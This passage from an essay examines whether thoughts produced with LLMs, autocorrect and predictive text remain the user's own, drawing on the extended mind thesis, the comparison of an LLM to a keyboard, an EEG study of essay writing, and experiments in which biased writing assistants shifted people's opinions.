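Critics also worry that the whole internet would count as part of the user's mind. Clark and Chalmers answered in 1998 that the internet would probably fail several of their conditions unless the user was "unusually computer-reliant, facile with the technology, and trusting". Smartphones have made the first two traits common. Suppose a man always has access to an online encyclopedia, consults it constantly and believes whatever he reads there. Without the condition of past endorsement, he would count as already believing the contents of millions of articles he has never opened.

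Keeping the fourth condition avoids that absurd result but excludes nearly everything an LLM writes. It is therefore hard to count an LLM's answers among the user's beliefs without accepting the absurd result. The claim about processes mostly avoids this problem, because an encyclopedia can be part of someone's thinking only while they are using it.

The philosopher Keith Lehrer raised a problem about knowledge with a character called Mr Truetemp. A surgeon has implanted a thermometer and computer in his head without telling him. The device gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature, and he accepts them without wondering where they come from. Lehrer holds that Mr Truetemp doesn't know the temperature, because he has no idea why his beliefs about it should be correct.

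Truetemp's implant is constantly present, easily reached and automatically trusted, and it is inside his skull. A defender of the extended mind thesis can answer that the implant may be part of his mind without giving him knowledge, since many beliefs fall short of knowledge. Otto is also better placed than Truetemp, because he knows where his notebook's entries came from. But many people who rely on an LLM are more like Truetemp, since they may know that an answer came from the program and still be unable to say why that particular answer should be right.

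Clark, in *What ‘Extended Me’ Knows*, recognises a dilemma: the better a tool fits in as part of the mind, the less opportunity its user has to exercise skill in judging it. He proposes that the brain does much of this judging unconsciously, because it constantly predicts what will happen next and can detect when something is wrong. This works well for temperature, since Truetemp would probably notice a problem if he suddenly believed that it was 104 degrees while he was shivering. It is less reassuring for an LLM's account of monetary history, because a fluent mistake may not conflict with anything the reader feels or already knows.

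### Midtended cognition

Otto's notebook never writes anything itself. In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025) argue that the classic conditions are inadequate for generative AI because those conditions assume that only the person creates anything. They compare working with such a system to making a pot from clay that shapes itself in anticipation of the potter's movements. They use "midtended cognition" for creation that the user partly intends and the system partly directs, although they deny that the system has purposes of its own. The term develops "midtention", which Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) introduced in *Transforming Agency*.

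Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo define midtention as what happens when a system's contributions become a constitutive part of a person's intentional creation, and the person keeps "some sense of agency or authorship" over the result. In their first example, which involves no AI, a conference speaker calls Gilles Deleuze inspiring but can't find the word to criticise his writing. A colleague offers "abstruse", and the speaker uses it. The speaker already held the opinion and recognised the word as the one he wanted.

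They distinguish such cases by how finely the contributions are interwoven, which they call depth. Asking for a whole essay and receiving one counts as conversation. Midtention begins when the system supplies words within a sentence the user is still composing. At the greatest depth, a device might intervene in the brain itself. On this account, Schnell was in conversation with Claude when he asked for a referee's report, while someone who accepts half a sentence from an email program is doing midtended cognition.

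Their other dimension, width, is how much of the user's context the system takes into account. A narrow system responds only to the last word typed, while the widest would draw on everything the user has ever written and read. A wide system fits the person better, but Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo point out that a company does the fitting, and its interests may differ from the user's. The better fit therefore may not make the work more authentic.

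They illustrate this with a diner who is having fish on a hot day and wants a fresh white wine. As he hesitates, his AI glasses play the name of one in his ear, and he orders it. The system has data on his tastes and the menu, but the wine's maker has also paid for promotion, and two other wines on the list might have suited him just as well. He had his own reasons for ordering a fresh white, but he ended up with that particular one because of the payment.

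The diner may still feel that the choice was his. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo accept that people adopt suggestions for many reasons, including laziness and fear that their own standards are lower than the machine's. They also accept that a sense of authorship doesn't guarantee an authentic product. Their definition describes how a person and a system produce something together, so it can't determine how much of the thinking was the person's.

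Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) describe a similar problem with beliefs in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*. In one example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks an LLM where to buy groceries and becomes a regular at the upmarket supermarket it names, though they might have chosen a cheaper one on their own. Guingrich and colleagues argue that a person can still feel autonomous when a belief depends on AI in this way. Such dependence is a loss of control only if the person would have adopted a different suggestion just as easily.

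### Trust and control

Automatic trust helps a tool count as part of the mind, but it can weaken the user's claim to the thought under the control test, which is whether the person's own reasons steered the thought. Otto avoids this problem because he judged each entry before he wrote it down, so his trust now rests on that earlier judgement.

The arrangement fails if somebody else can write in the notebook. Frankel describes a 2019 experiment at the University of Waterloo in which volunteers typed a list of words to help them remember it. When the researchers secretly added a word to the typed list, the volunteers were highly confident it had been there all along. They trusted the list as they would their own memory, so they had no reason to question the extra word.

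An LLM's user is in a similar position with each new answer, because she has no earlier judgement to rely on. If she trusts the answer automatically, the LLM meets Clark and Chalmers's third condition, but she might also have accepted the opposite answer. If she weighs it against her own reasons, she has a stronger claim to the thinking, but the LLM is less like Otto's notebook. Clark recommends weighing the answers when he advises treating AI as an erratic colleague, which is not how people treat their own memory.

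Some versions of the extended mind thesis relax the demand for automatic trust. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) describes "second wave" theorists who think a tool can extend the mind by complementing the brain, without doing the same job as any part of it. Smart, Andrada and Clowes, in *Phenomenal Transparency and the Extended Mind*, argue that a tool can be part of the mind even when its user notices it. On these views, an LLM could be part of a writer's thinking even if she questioned every line of its answer. This is the most plausible way to apply the thesis to LLMs. But her control would then come from her questioning, and someone who thinks the LLM is only an aid can credit her just as much for that.

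Control doesn't require checking everything. A shopkeeper who trusts his calculator would stop trusting it if it gave 5 as the answer to 2 + 2, so his trust responds to reasons even when he doesn't check a particular sum. A programmer's trust in an LLM can work the same way if she finds out quickly when the code fails. A columnist who lets an LLM choose the main argument of every article gets no such warning, because several choices would have been defensible. He could defer to it for years without learning how different his articles would have been without it.

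Counting the tool as part of the thinker also changes what "I" refers to. Clark and Chalmers accept this and regard Otto himself as a system made up of a biological organism and outside resources. If the thinker in Schnell's case was Schnell together with Claude, "the thinking was mine" could be true of the pair, but a reader would not learn from it what Schnell contributed. Clark and Chalmers grant that the abilities people carry with them everywhere are of interest in their own right, and an examiner who asks students to leave their phones outside wants to test those abilities.

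## Keyboards and the claim that only the words came from the machine

Someone who compares an LLM to a keyboard doesn't need the extended mind thesis, because a keyboard does no thinking that its owner would have to claim. Schnell's appeal to his "own thinking" and Druckenmiller's to his "message" both lean on the same idea, that the machine's part was only the wording. As an argument, it runs:

1. The user's thought is complete before the tool acts.
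2. The tool only puts that thought into words.
3. A complete thought still belongs to the same person when something else puts it into words.
4. So the thought is still the user's.

We can accept premise 3, since the opinions in a Danish minister's speech remain the minister's when an interpreter turns it into English. The other two premises are doubtful, and premise 1 is often false even for people using keyboards. Many start typing with half an idea and finish it on the screen. The result is still theirs, because the keyboard adds no ideas and they do the rest of the thinking themselves. An LLM can supply the other half of the idea, so an LLM user's claim to the result depends on premise 1, while a typist's does not.

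### What a writer has before the words

James O'Sullivan argues in *Writing is thinking* that premise 1 is never true. He says people have only a hunch before they prompt an LLM, and that the hunch is "compatible with thousands of articulations", many of them contradictory. By writing, they find out which of these they can defend.

The hunch that rent control hurts tenants, for example, could mean that landlords stop making repairs, in which case a repair subsidy might solve the problem. It could also mean that existing tenants do well while newcomers find nothing to rent, in which case the subsidy wouldn't address the problem. A person with the hunch may not notice that these are different claims until they try to write the sentence explaining it, and if an LLM writes that sentence, they may never notice.

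There is good evidence that writing helps people think. In *Writing Is Not Thinking*, the economist Johan Fourie cites a meta-analysis of 56 school experiments in which writing about a subject improved learning by about 0.30 standard deviations on average, enough to lift an average pupil above roughly 62 percent of the others. But that doesn't mean writing is the only way people think.

Dictation is an obvious difficulty for O'Sullivan, since Milton dictated *Paradise Lost* and Henry James dictated his later novels. He answers that authors who dictate still form, hear and revise each sentence themselves. He is right about dictation, but his answer weakens his larger claim. If James could think aloud, so can a woman who spends a week arguing a case with a colleague. She may have settled what she thinks in those conversations before she asks an LLM for prose, even though the words she publishes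 are different.

In *AI writing ≠ AI outsourcing*, the philosopher Jimmy Alfonso Licon (2026) accepts that writing is thinking but replies that "thinking isn't only writing". He says that he learned a great deal by pitching ideas to colleagues, and that Socrates wrote nothing.

So premise 1 is sometimes true, but users can't easily tell when. In The Transmitter's *Betting blind on AI and the scientific mind*, Requarth describes a scientist stuck on the aims page of a grant application. The scientist may be tired, lack the right words, or have a gap in the reasoning. An LLM would supply only words in the second case, but all three feel the same at the time. Requarth doubts that experts can tell them apart, because research finds that people judge their own learning badly. Students, for instance, report learning more from polished lectures than from active participation, although the reverse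 is true. That research isn't about writers, but it is a reason to give little weight to the claim "I already knew what I wanted to say."

### The first draft as a default

Despite his title, Fourie agrees that authors discover much of an argument by writing it. But he says that people can often hand over the work of turning settled content into good sentences, while they lose more if they hand over the work of first putting a problem into words. *Procedural Collapse* (2026) makes a similar distinction in LLM-assisted writing and calls the second kind of work "constitutive" because it changes what the writer understands.

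In Fourie's example, an economic historian weighs two explanations of what she found in an archive. One is familiar, and the other explains a document that the familiar one can't. If she asks an LLM for a draft before stating the problem herself, she will usually get a clear version of the familiar explanation. She can still change it, but she is then editing a finished text instead of building an account from the archive.

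Faster drafting ought to help her. If she has 40 hours, and each version of the argument takes seven hours to write and one to check, she can examine five versions. If an LLM cuts the writing to one hour, she can examine 20. Fourie suggests two ways in which the first draft could spoil this gain.

The first draft may become the standard by which she judges later ones. Fourie models this roughly as:

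perceived quality = true quality + α × similarity to the first draft + random error

The weight α is larger when the author is less certain. Suppose an original version has a true quality of 7 and a similarity of 0.1, while a familiar version has a true quality of 6 and a similarity of 0.9. If α is 2 and there is no random error, she scores them at 7.2 and 7.8 and keeps the worse one. Producing more versions may not help, because she overrates every familiar one in the same way.

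The draft is also a default, since the author will have a plausible manuscript even if she does nothing more. Suppose another attempt would take 4 units of effort now and bring 6 units of improvement to the paper later. A patient author would make the attempt, but one who values later benefits at 60 percent of their full value would count the improvement as 3.6, less than the effort, and stop.

Fourie says that nobody has tested either effect on scholars. The nearest evidence includes an older experiment in which engineers copied flaws from an example design despite a warning about them, and autocomplete experiments in which suggestions shifted writers' opinions. Defaults also have less influence on people with strong preferences. Fourie therefore recommends that authors write down their question, main claim, evidence and doubts before they ask for finished prose. An author who does this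 comes much closer to satisfying premise 1 than the historian does.

Early help can cut short a writer's thinking even when she understands everything she accepts. *Early Epistemic Settlement in AI-Assisted Writing* (2026) opens with an author who is trying to qualify a claim and begins to see how some loosely grouped observations fit together. An LLM then offers a usable qualification. She can explain why it works, so she passes the understanding test for that sentence. But if she moves on, she may never finish working out how the observations fit together, and neither she nor her readers will know what she missed.

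### When new wording changes the claim

An LLM can also alter a finished thought, which would make premise 2 false. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three LLMs revise 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT's release. They then compared the results with the students' own revisions. The LLMs' versions moved further from the first drafts, and mostly in the same direction, even when they were told to correct only the grammar.

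One student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready for them. In a grammar edit, Claude Haiku reversed the comparison to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but kept the conclusion that America was not ready.

The task was harder than ordinary proofreading, though, because the LLMs also received an expert's comments on each essay. These covered content as well as surface errors, so the instructions could conflict. The researchers also measured the shifts by converting each text into a list of numbers, which reflects style as well as meaning. Reversals like the one above are therefore stronger evidence than the average shift.

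Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them an LLM to use as they liked. Those who had it generate much of their text were 69 percent more likely than people without an LLM to end up with a neutral essay. They rated their essays as less in their own voice but were about as satisfied with them. But the heavy users had chosen to rely on the LLM, and people without a firm opinion may be more likely to do that.

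### Defences that give up the keyboard

The better defences of writing with AI don't need premise 2. Licon compares two bloggers who publish AI-written posts. One enters a couple of prompts and publishes whatever comes back. The other reads the sources, outlines the post, challenges every sentence the model writes and proofreads the result. A detector would flag both posts, but Licon thinks only the first blogger has outsourced the thinking. The second can explain and defend the post without AI, notices the model's mistakes, and knows the sources independently of the model's descriptions of them.

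The best sign that her own reasons steered the argument is that she caught the model's mistakes along the way. Being able to defend the post is weaker evidence, because she could have learned to do that afterwards. She did the thinking because she judged what the model proposed. But she wasn't using the model as a keyboard, since a keyboard doesn't propose anything she could dispute. Saying that the model only supplied the words would leave out the judging, which was most of her work.

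The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly (2026), in *Writing with AI*, compares AI instead to a pedal-assist bicycle, which takes riders further the harder they pedal, though he concedes that AI also has a "no-pedal" mode. The writer Ted Chiang argues that art results from many choices and that a hundred-word prompt contains only about a hundred. O'Reilly replies that photographers make far fewer choices than painters, and that a lifetime of reading may lie behind a short prompt. That is true, but the reading affects the result only through what the person asks for, accepts and changes.

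O'Reilly's account of his own essay shows that counting words can be misleading. He gave Claude a 300-word prompt, got back a 660-word draft, and turned that into a 3,000-word essay. He estimates that 40 or 50 of its words came from Claude. But Claude also suggested that he engage with Chiang, and his reply to Chiang became a large part of the essay. He had already read Chiang's article, and he reread it and disagreed with it, so the reply passes the control test even though Claude suggested it.

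Stephen Downes (2026), in his own *Writing with AI*, objects to a smaller detail. O'Reilly quoted the painter Paul Delaroche, whom he had never heard of until Claude supplied the quotation. Downes usually cites people he has already read and whose relevance he saw himself, so he asks what O'Reilly could have meant by the quotation. O'Reilly could have answered, because he had looked into the quotation and told readers it was probably apocryphal. Downes is right that O'Reilly didn't make the connection himself, but that matters only under the origin test.

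### Thamus and Nietzsche

People worried about how writing tools affect thought long before LLMs. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, the god Theuth offers writing to King Thamus as an aid to memory and wisdom. Thamus replies that people who rely on writing will let their memories weaken, and will seem wise without being wise. In 1882 Friedrich Nietzsche, working on a typewriter, remarked that "our writing tools are also working on our thoughts", in the translation Fourie quotes. O'Reilly found that moving from a typewriter to a word processor made him less attached to what he had already written and more willing to throw it out.

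These examples support the keyboard argument's conclusion but undermine premise 2. If Nietzsche's thoughts were still his after the typewriter influenced them, then a tool can influence a thought without taking it away from its owner. But then the typewriter did more than put finished thoughts into words. A person who says that an LLM is only a keyboard, and then adds that keyboards shape thought too, has moved to a different argument.

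The argument that no tool is neutral is the better one, but it proves less than it seems to. A typewriter that is tiring to use may shorten a writer's sentences on every subject, but it doesn't favour one explanation of inflation over another. An LLM asked about inflation gives a particular explanation and reasons to believe it. Fourie notes that neither print nor the word processor normally supplied an explanation, though ghostwriters did for people who could pay. He concludes that LLMs differ from ghostwriters in price and scale rather than in kind.

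Thamus's complaint about memory is about what people can do later without the tool, which is a separate question from who did the thinking this time. Bruce Schneier, a security expert quoted in Willison (2026), calls the policy memos he assigns "gym tasks, not work tasks". Their purpose is to give students exercise, since the world doesn't need more memos. A student who has an LLM write one misses that exercise even if she sincerely holds every opinion in it.

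### The MIT essay study

The best-known experiment on the subject is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They recruited students from five universities around Boston and gave them 20 minutes to write a short essay on a question such as whether we should always think before we speak, according to Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*. Fifty-four students completed three sessions: 18 used ChatGPT, 18 used Google without AI answers, and 18 had no tools.

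The students wore electroencephalography (EEG) caps, which record electrical activity in the brain. The researchers used the recordings to estimate connectivity, or how strongly signals from different parts of the brain were related. Connectivity was strongest in the group without tools and weakest in the ChatGPT group. ChatGPT users also reported the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote from what they had written minutes earlier.

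Eighteen students returned for a fourth session and switched conditions. Those who had used ChatGPT and now wrote unaided showed more connectivity than before, but less than students who had worked without tools from the start. Those who moved from unaided writing to ChatGPT also showed an increase. Frankel linked this second result to Clark's advice to think first, and it fits the idea that the order matters. But the students had already written about these topics, so familiarity could also explain some of the change.

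Kosmyna and colleagues call their study preliminary, and Kosmyna told Scientific American that more connectivity isn't necessarily better, because it can be a sign of deep engagement but also of inefficient thinking or overload. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) make the sharpest criticisms in their *Comment on* the study. They calculate that such a design needs about 159 participants. They also say that the researchers may have run up to 1,000 statistical tests on the EEG data without clearly explaining how they corrected for so many comparisons. With that many tests, some differences will look significant by chance. The researchers also contradict themselves about which group quoted its essays more accurately in the fourth session. Evangelista (2026), in *Débito cognitivo ou déficit metodológico?*, argues that the study's faults are conceptual as well as technical.

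The quoting result from the earlier sessions is more reliable, but it hardly bears on the keyboard argument. People who say that only the words came from the machine already admit that they didn't write the words, so we should expect them to have trouble quoting them. Asking them to defend the essay's argument would be more informative. Stanković and colleagues note that the researchers asked participants about their arguments but reported no results from those questions.

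The finding about ownership is more relevant. Stanković and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT users may have felt less ownership because they had contributed less. If so, the users could tell that ChatGPT had contributed more than a keyboard would.

No direct replication appears to have been published by early December 2026. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) does not use the EEG results as evidence of competence and treats the findings on ownership and recall as a limited signal. The closest later experiment is a pilot by Christenson, de Langis and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior*. They assigned 24 students to write one essay with no LLM, with at most three prompts, or with unlimited access. Five of the eight students with limited access would have submitted the essay as independent work, compared with two of the eight with unlimited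 access.

A gap of three students is far too small to draw conclusions from. The limited chatbot also had instructions to encourage students to develop their own ideas, so the cap on prompts may not explain the gap. Students with unlimited access spent the most time writing, averaging 30.4 minutes compared with 22.5 for those without an LLM, so weaker ownership doesn't have to result from rushing.

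### Two requests to the same program

Suppose a woman records her thoughts about the town library:

> They're shutting it Mondays to save, what, roughly forty thousand a year, but Monday's when the job club's in, about thirty people, and there's nowhere else with free computers, so, um, I'd rather they shut Saturday afternoons.

She asks an LLM to clean this up, and it returns:

> The council plans to close the library on Mondays to save roughly £40,000 a year. But about thirty people attend the job club that day, and nowhere else in town has free computers. I would rather the library closed on Saturday afternoons.

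The paragraph keeps her claims, her reasons and their order. If the job club met on Thursdays, she would have said something different and the paragraph would be different too. So the keyboard analogy is nearly right here, except that she never mentioned the council or said "in town".

Small edits can change what a text claims. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) gives the example of an AI edit that turns "roughly 1.5 percent water" into "exactly 1.5 percent". If the true value is 1.49 percent, the original is right and the edited version is wrong. Similarly, if the LLM had changed "I would rather" to "the council should", it would have turned the woman's preference into a recommendation. She can catch such changes by comparing the two paragraphs.

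Her neighbour types, "The library should stay open on Mondays. Give me five arguments." The LLM might mention people looking for work, children with nowhere to go after school, older people who live alone, how little closing would save, and how hard it is to restore a service once the staff have left. The LLM has then supplied all the support for the neighbour's conclusion. Perhaps his real reason is that he likes to read the newspapers there on Mondays. If so, the five reasons in his article won't tell readers why he holds this view.

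He could still make some of the arguments his own. He might look up the library's budget, find that the saving is large, and drop the fourth argument or change his mind. His own reasons would then determine what the article says. But if he would have published five arguments in favour of closing on Mondays just as readily, had he asked for them, his reasons did not determine what it argued. With only a keyboard, he would have had one sentence and would have had to work out for himself why anyone should believe it.

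## Autocorrect and predictive text

Autocorrect and predictive text fall somewhere between a keyboard and an LLM that supplies arguments. Both put words on the screen that the user didn't type, but few people would think a message is less the sender's own because a phone changed "teh" to "the". A defender of LLMs can reasonably ask why help with a whole paragraph should be different.

### How autocorrect works

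The standard account of autocorrect is the noisy channel model, which treats a typing error like interference on a telephone line. The writer has a word in mind, something garbles it on the way to the screen, and the program works backwards from the garbled letters. Church and Gale (1991), in *Probability scoring for spelling correction*, explicitly state the central assumption that "the typist knows what words he or she wants to type".

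For each candidate word w, the program needs the probability that the writer meant w, given the letters on the screen. Bayes' rule breaks this into parts that the program can estimate:

P(w | typed letters) = P(w) × P(typed letters | w) / P(typed letters)

The bottom term is the same for every candidate, so the program can ignore it and choose the word with the highest P(w) × P(typed letters | w). The first factor is how common the word is. The second is how often people who mean that word type those letters. Here is the calculation for "teh", with invented numbers:

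| Word meant | How common it is | Chance of typing "teh" when meaning it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.0001 |
| teh | 0.000001 | 0.95 | 0.00000095 |
| tech | 0.0001 | 0.003 | 0.0000003 |
| ten | 0.0003 | 0.0005 | 0.00000015 |

The product for "the" is about 100 times that for the next candidate, so the program changes "teh" to "the". But "teh" is also the Malay word for tea. If someone in Kuala Lumpur uses it once per thousand words, its product rises to 0.00095 and the program should leave it alone.

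Word frequency often isn't enough to identify the intended word. *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of "acress", typed in a description of a "stellar and versatile" performer. Based only on word frequency and likely typing errors, "across" scores slightly higher than "actress" (2.8 to 2.7). When the program also considers the words on either side, "actress" fits about 200 times better. Church and Gale found that human judges were extremely reluctant to pick a correction without seeing some of the surrounding text.

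The program must also check words that look correct, because between 25 and 40 percent of spelling errors produce another real word, as in "fifteen minuets". But it may then replace a rare but correct word, such as a surname, with a common one. To reduce this risk, some systems change a word only when the alternative is more likely by a set margin.

Keyboard software estimates how common a word is largely from other people's writing, which may be a poor guide to a particular user. *Open-Source FUTO Keyboard Layouts and Predictive Text for a Few Endangered Languages* (2026) describes a study in which autocorrect and prediction designed for English frustrated Irish speakers. But an Irish speaker whose phone changes her word to an English one can see that it isn't what she meant. If she sends the message without noticing, she may have to explain the mistake, though nobody would say the English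 word was her own thought.

### How predictive text works

Predictive text ranks words by their probability given the preceding text. The simplest method is to count how often each word follows the preceding ones. In Jurafsky and Martin's figures, "the" follows "two of" about 48 percent of the time, and "them" about 0.14 percent. Newer keyboards replace the counts with a small neural network that can use more of the sentence.

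The two features are closely related. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Search Space in Gboard Decoder*, explain that Google's phone keyboard uses language models to correct typos, complete words and predict the next one. An autocorrect program that considers context ranks words by

P(w | preceding text) × P(typed letters | w)

Before the user types any letters of the new word, the second factor is 1 for every candidate, so the formula reduces to the one for predictive text.

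Suppose a woman has typed "The plan is", and the model gives "good" a probability of 0.1, "great" 0.04 and "grim" 0.0005. The program suggests "good" first. If she then types "gr", it suggests "great" first, because few people who mean "good" start that way. If she types "gri", it suggests "grim" first, although the model initially gave "good" a probability 200 times higher. Each letter adds evidence of which word she means, so the model's initial probabilities have less effect on the suggestions.

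Autocorrect tries to restore a word the user already meant, so it can get that word wrong. Predictive text can suggest a word before she has typed any letters, when it has no evidence of which word she means and she may not have settled on one. If she hasn't, the suggestion can't be wrong about what she meant.

That makes it hard to judge a prediction by whether the user keeps it. Zhang and colleagues assess their keyboard partly by the share of words that users modify, which is between 4.5 and 7 percent in the languages they studied. This is a sensible measure for autocorrect, because people usually change a word that isn't the one they meant. But if the woman taps "good" because it is there, she'll have no reason to change it, even if she would have kept "risky" just as readily.

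Most predictions don't raise this problem. Someone who types "Sorry, I'm running" and taps "late" almost certainly had the word in mind, and the phone has only saved some typing. The case is doubtful when the predicted word commits the writer to an opinion she hasn't yet formed.

### Counting the user's choices

Information theory offers a way to measure how much of a text the user chose. Its unit, the bit, is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Someone who takes one of three suggestions supplies at most log₂(3) bits, or about 1.6, and less if the choice is predictable. If people take one suggestion 90 percent of the time and each of the other two 5 percent of the time, the average is about 0.6 bits.

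In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess the next letter of a passage and estimated from their guesses that English carries roughly one bit of information per letter. A 20-word message of 100 letters therefore contains about 100 bits if the user types it unaided, but at most 32 if she picks every word from three suggestions.

The same calculation can be applied to LLMs. At about one bit per letter, counting spaces, the request "Write an essay arguing that the town library should stay open" contains about 60 bits, and an essay of 3,000 letters contains about 3,000. The request can therefore determine only about 2 percent of the essay's information, and the rest depends on the model's probabilities and its random choices among likely tokens. This figure is rough, and would be 4 percent if the LLM's prose were twice as predictable as ordinary English.

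But bits don't measure thought, because they depend on how many alternatives a person ruled out and not on whether the person had any reason to. Someone who hits 26 letter keys and a space bar at random supplies log₂(27), or about 4.75 bits, with each keystroke. Sixty random keystrokes contain 285 bits, nearly five times as many as the request for an essay, and no other way of typing on those keys supplies more. A judge who spends three weeks hearing evidence and then chooses between "guilty" and "not guilty" supplies at most one bit.

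*Value Over Language Model* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) tries to measure something closer to a contribution, namely how much of a text's content goes beyond what an LLM would have written anyway. The idea comes from a baseball statistic that compares each player with a cheap, easily found replacement. Here the replacement is a text that an LLM writes from a bare description of the task, such as a newspaper headline.

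Their method works in four steps:

1. An LLM lists the facts in the text.
2. The LLM writes a new version from that list, and the program calculates how improbable this version would be if the LLM had only the headline to go on. It does the same for the replacement text.
3. If the new version is significantly less probable than the replacement's, the program deletes some facts and repeats the comparison.
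4. When the difference disappears, the score is the share of facts that the program has deleted.

An article that lost 14 of its 20 facts would score 0.7. The program scores only versions the LLM has written, so the author's style affects the result much less than it would affect an AI detector.

In a test on news articles, the median score was 0.7 for articles by human journalists and 0 for articles an LLM wrote from the headline. The human articles scored about the same after an LLM translated them into German or Korean and back. The woman who dictated her thoughts about the library should therefore get credit for the points about the job club and the forty thousand pounds, even though an LLM wrote her sentences.

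The method has trouble with AI text from other sources. Articles by a different LLM, and AI articles that a paraphrasing program had disguised, scored between the human articles and the replacements, although no person had added anything to them. School essays scored lower than news articles, which Sharma and colleagues attribute to pupils using fewer little-known facts.

The explanation is plausible, and it limits what the score can mean. A pupil who works out a familiar objection to rent control by herself would score low, because an LLM would have produced it too, while a columnist who invents a statistic would score high. The method is closer to the origin test than to the control test, since it looks for content that didn't come from the model without checking whether anyone had reasons for including it.

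### Suggestions that move opinions

Researchers can test control more directly by randomly assigning people to write with or without a particular set of suggestions. If the two groups' opinions then differ on average, the suggestions caused the difference. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026) reports two such experiments with 2,582 participants.

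In the first experiment described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided. Another saw suggestions from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which the researchers had set up to favour testing. As people in this group typed, phrases of about 24 words appeared, which they could accept with the tab key. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without suggestions. Everyone then completed a survey that mixed the question about testing with questions on unrelated topics to hide the study's purpose.

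On a scale from 1 to 5, people who wrote with the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than the unaided group. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30 percent who accepted none of the suggested words. The list of arguments had a weaker effect than the suggestions.

The second experiment used GPT-4, a more capable model, and had 1,097 participants. The researchers recorded participants' opinions weeks in advance, then assigned each person to write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The suggestions leaned left or right depending on the topic. People who saw them moved from their earlier opinions towards the position the suggestions favoured, while the unaided group did not.

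Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives an example in which a participant had typed only "In my view". The AI continued that the death penalty should be illegal in America because it violates the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. The suggestion supplied both an opinion and a reason for it before the participant had expressed an opinion.

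About three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking. Telling people about the bias, whether before they wrote or immediately afterwards, did not reduce the shift. "Their attitudes about the issues still shifted," the senior researcher, Mor Naaman, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

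A change of opinion doesn't prove that someone has lost control of it. The argument from the Eighth Amendment is a real one, so someone persuaded by it has changed their mind for a reason. The failed warnings are more troubling. Someone who learns that a program has shown them only one side has a good reason to wonder what the other side would say, and to be less sure in the meantime. The participants' average opinion should therefore have moved at least partly back after the warnings. It didn't, so in this respect their opinions did not respond to a reason they had to be less sure.

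The comparison with the list is harder to interpret. Williams-Ceci and colleagues take it as evidence that people are influenced partly by working the AI's views into their own writing. But one group saw the arguments before writing and the other saw them while writing, which could also affect the results. The experiments don't identify the psychological mechanism or show whether the shift lasts. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or find the suggested arguments easier to recall.

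The researchers also designed the assistants to be one-sided. The experiments therefore show what such suggestions can do, but they are weaker evidence about what an ordinary email program does, and weaker still about a phone that offers one word at a time.

### What people do with suggestions they reject

The 2026 experiments built on *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), in which 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Afterwards, 45 percent of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good, compared with 35 percent of those who wrote unaided. So the assistant must have changed the answers of at least one person in ten.

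Laziness only partly explains the assistant's influence on the opinions in participants' posts. Participants typed 63 percent of their sentences entirely by themselves. The influence was stronger in hurried posts, but it also affected people who spent four to six minutes on the required five sentences.

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, examined the records of 1,291 of these writing sessions to find out how the influence worked. When people saw at least one suggestion about a topic, such as loneliness or addiction, the odds that their essay mentioned it were about four times as high. The odds that they mentioned it in words they had typed themselves were 1.65 times as high. Some of this link probably runs the other way, because an assistant tends to suggest more about a topic the writer has already raised. But people were randomly assigned an assistant, and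 those given the critical one wrote more about harms.

Bhat and colleagues also interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions. One said he hadn't been influenced, "because in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions." Another disliked the assistant's cheerful view of social media and wrote against it, so the assistant still determined what he wrote about. Two participants eventually trusted the assistant enough to accept sentences without reading them to the end.

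These accounts help explain how people who accepted no suggestions could still change their minds. A writer who rejects a suggested sentence has still read it and may spend the next few minutes responding to it. Druckenmiller says he turned down many suggestions, but this is therefore weaker evidence of independent thinking than it sounds.

Naaman told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before turning to AI, so that he knows the "seed" of the idea is his. Fourie gives scholars similar advice. The experiments haven't tested this advice, although participants in the second one had recorded their opinions weeks earlier and their opinions still shifted. But ticking a box on a survey takes much less thought than writing down one's reasons, so the advice may still work.

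### Writing that becomes more alike

A program that ranks words by what usually comes next tends to suggest the same next word to different people. If 10,000 people begin a review with "The staff were" and the most likely next word is "friendly", all of them may see it, including those who would have written "patient" or "rushed". Accepting the suggestion changes each review only trivially, but together these changes make the reviews more alike. Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos found in 2020 that predictive text led people to write more predictably.

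Later studies have found the same tendency in style and subject matter. For *AI suggestions homogenize writing toward western styles and diminish cultural nuances* (2025), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha gave 118 people in India and the United States writing tasks related to their own cultures. With AI suggestions, the Indian participants adopted more Western writing styles. They also gained less speed than the Americans. Bhat and colleagues found that people who wrote the social media essays with an assistant covered a narrower range of topics than people who wrote without one.

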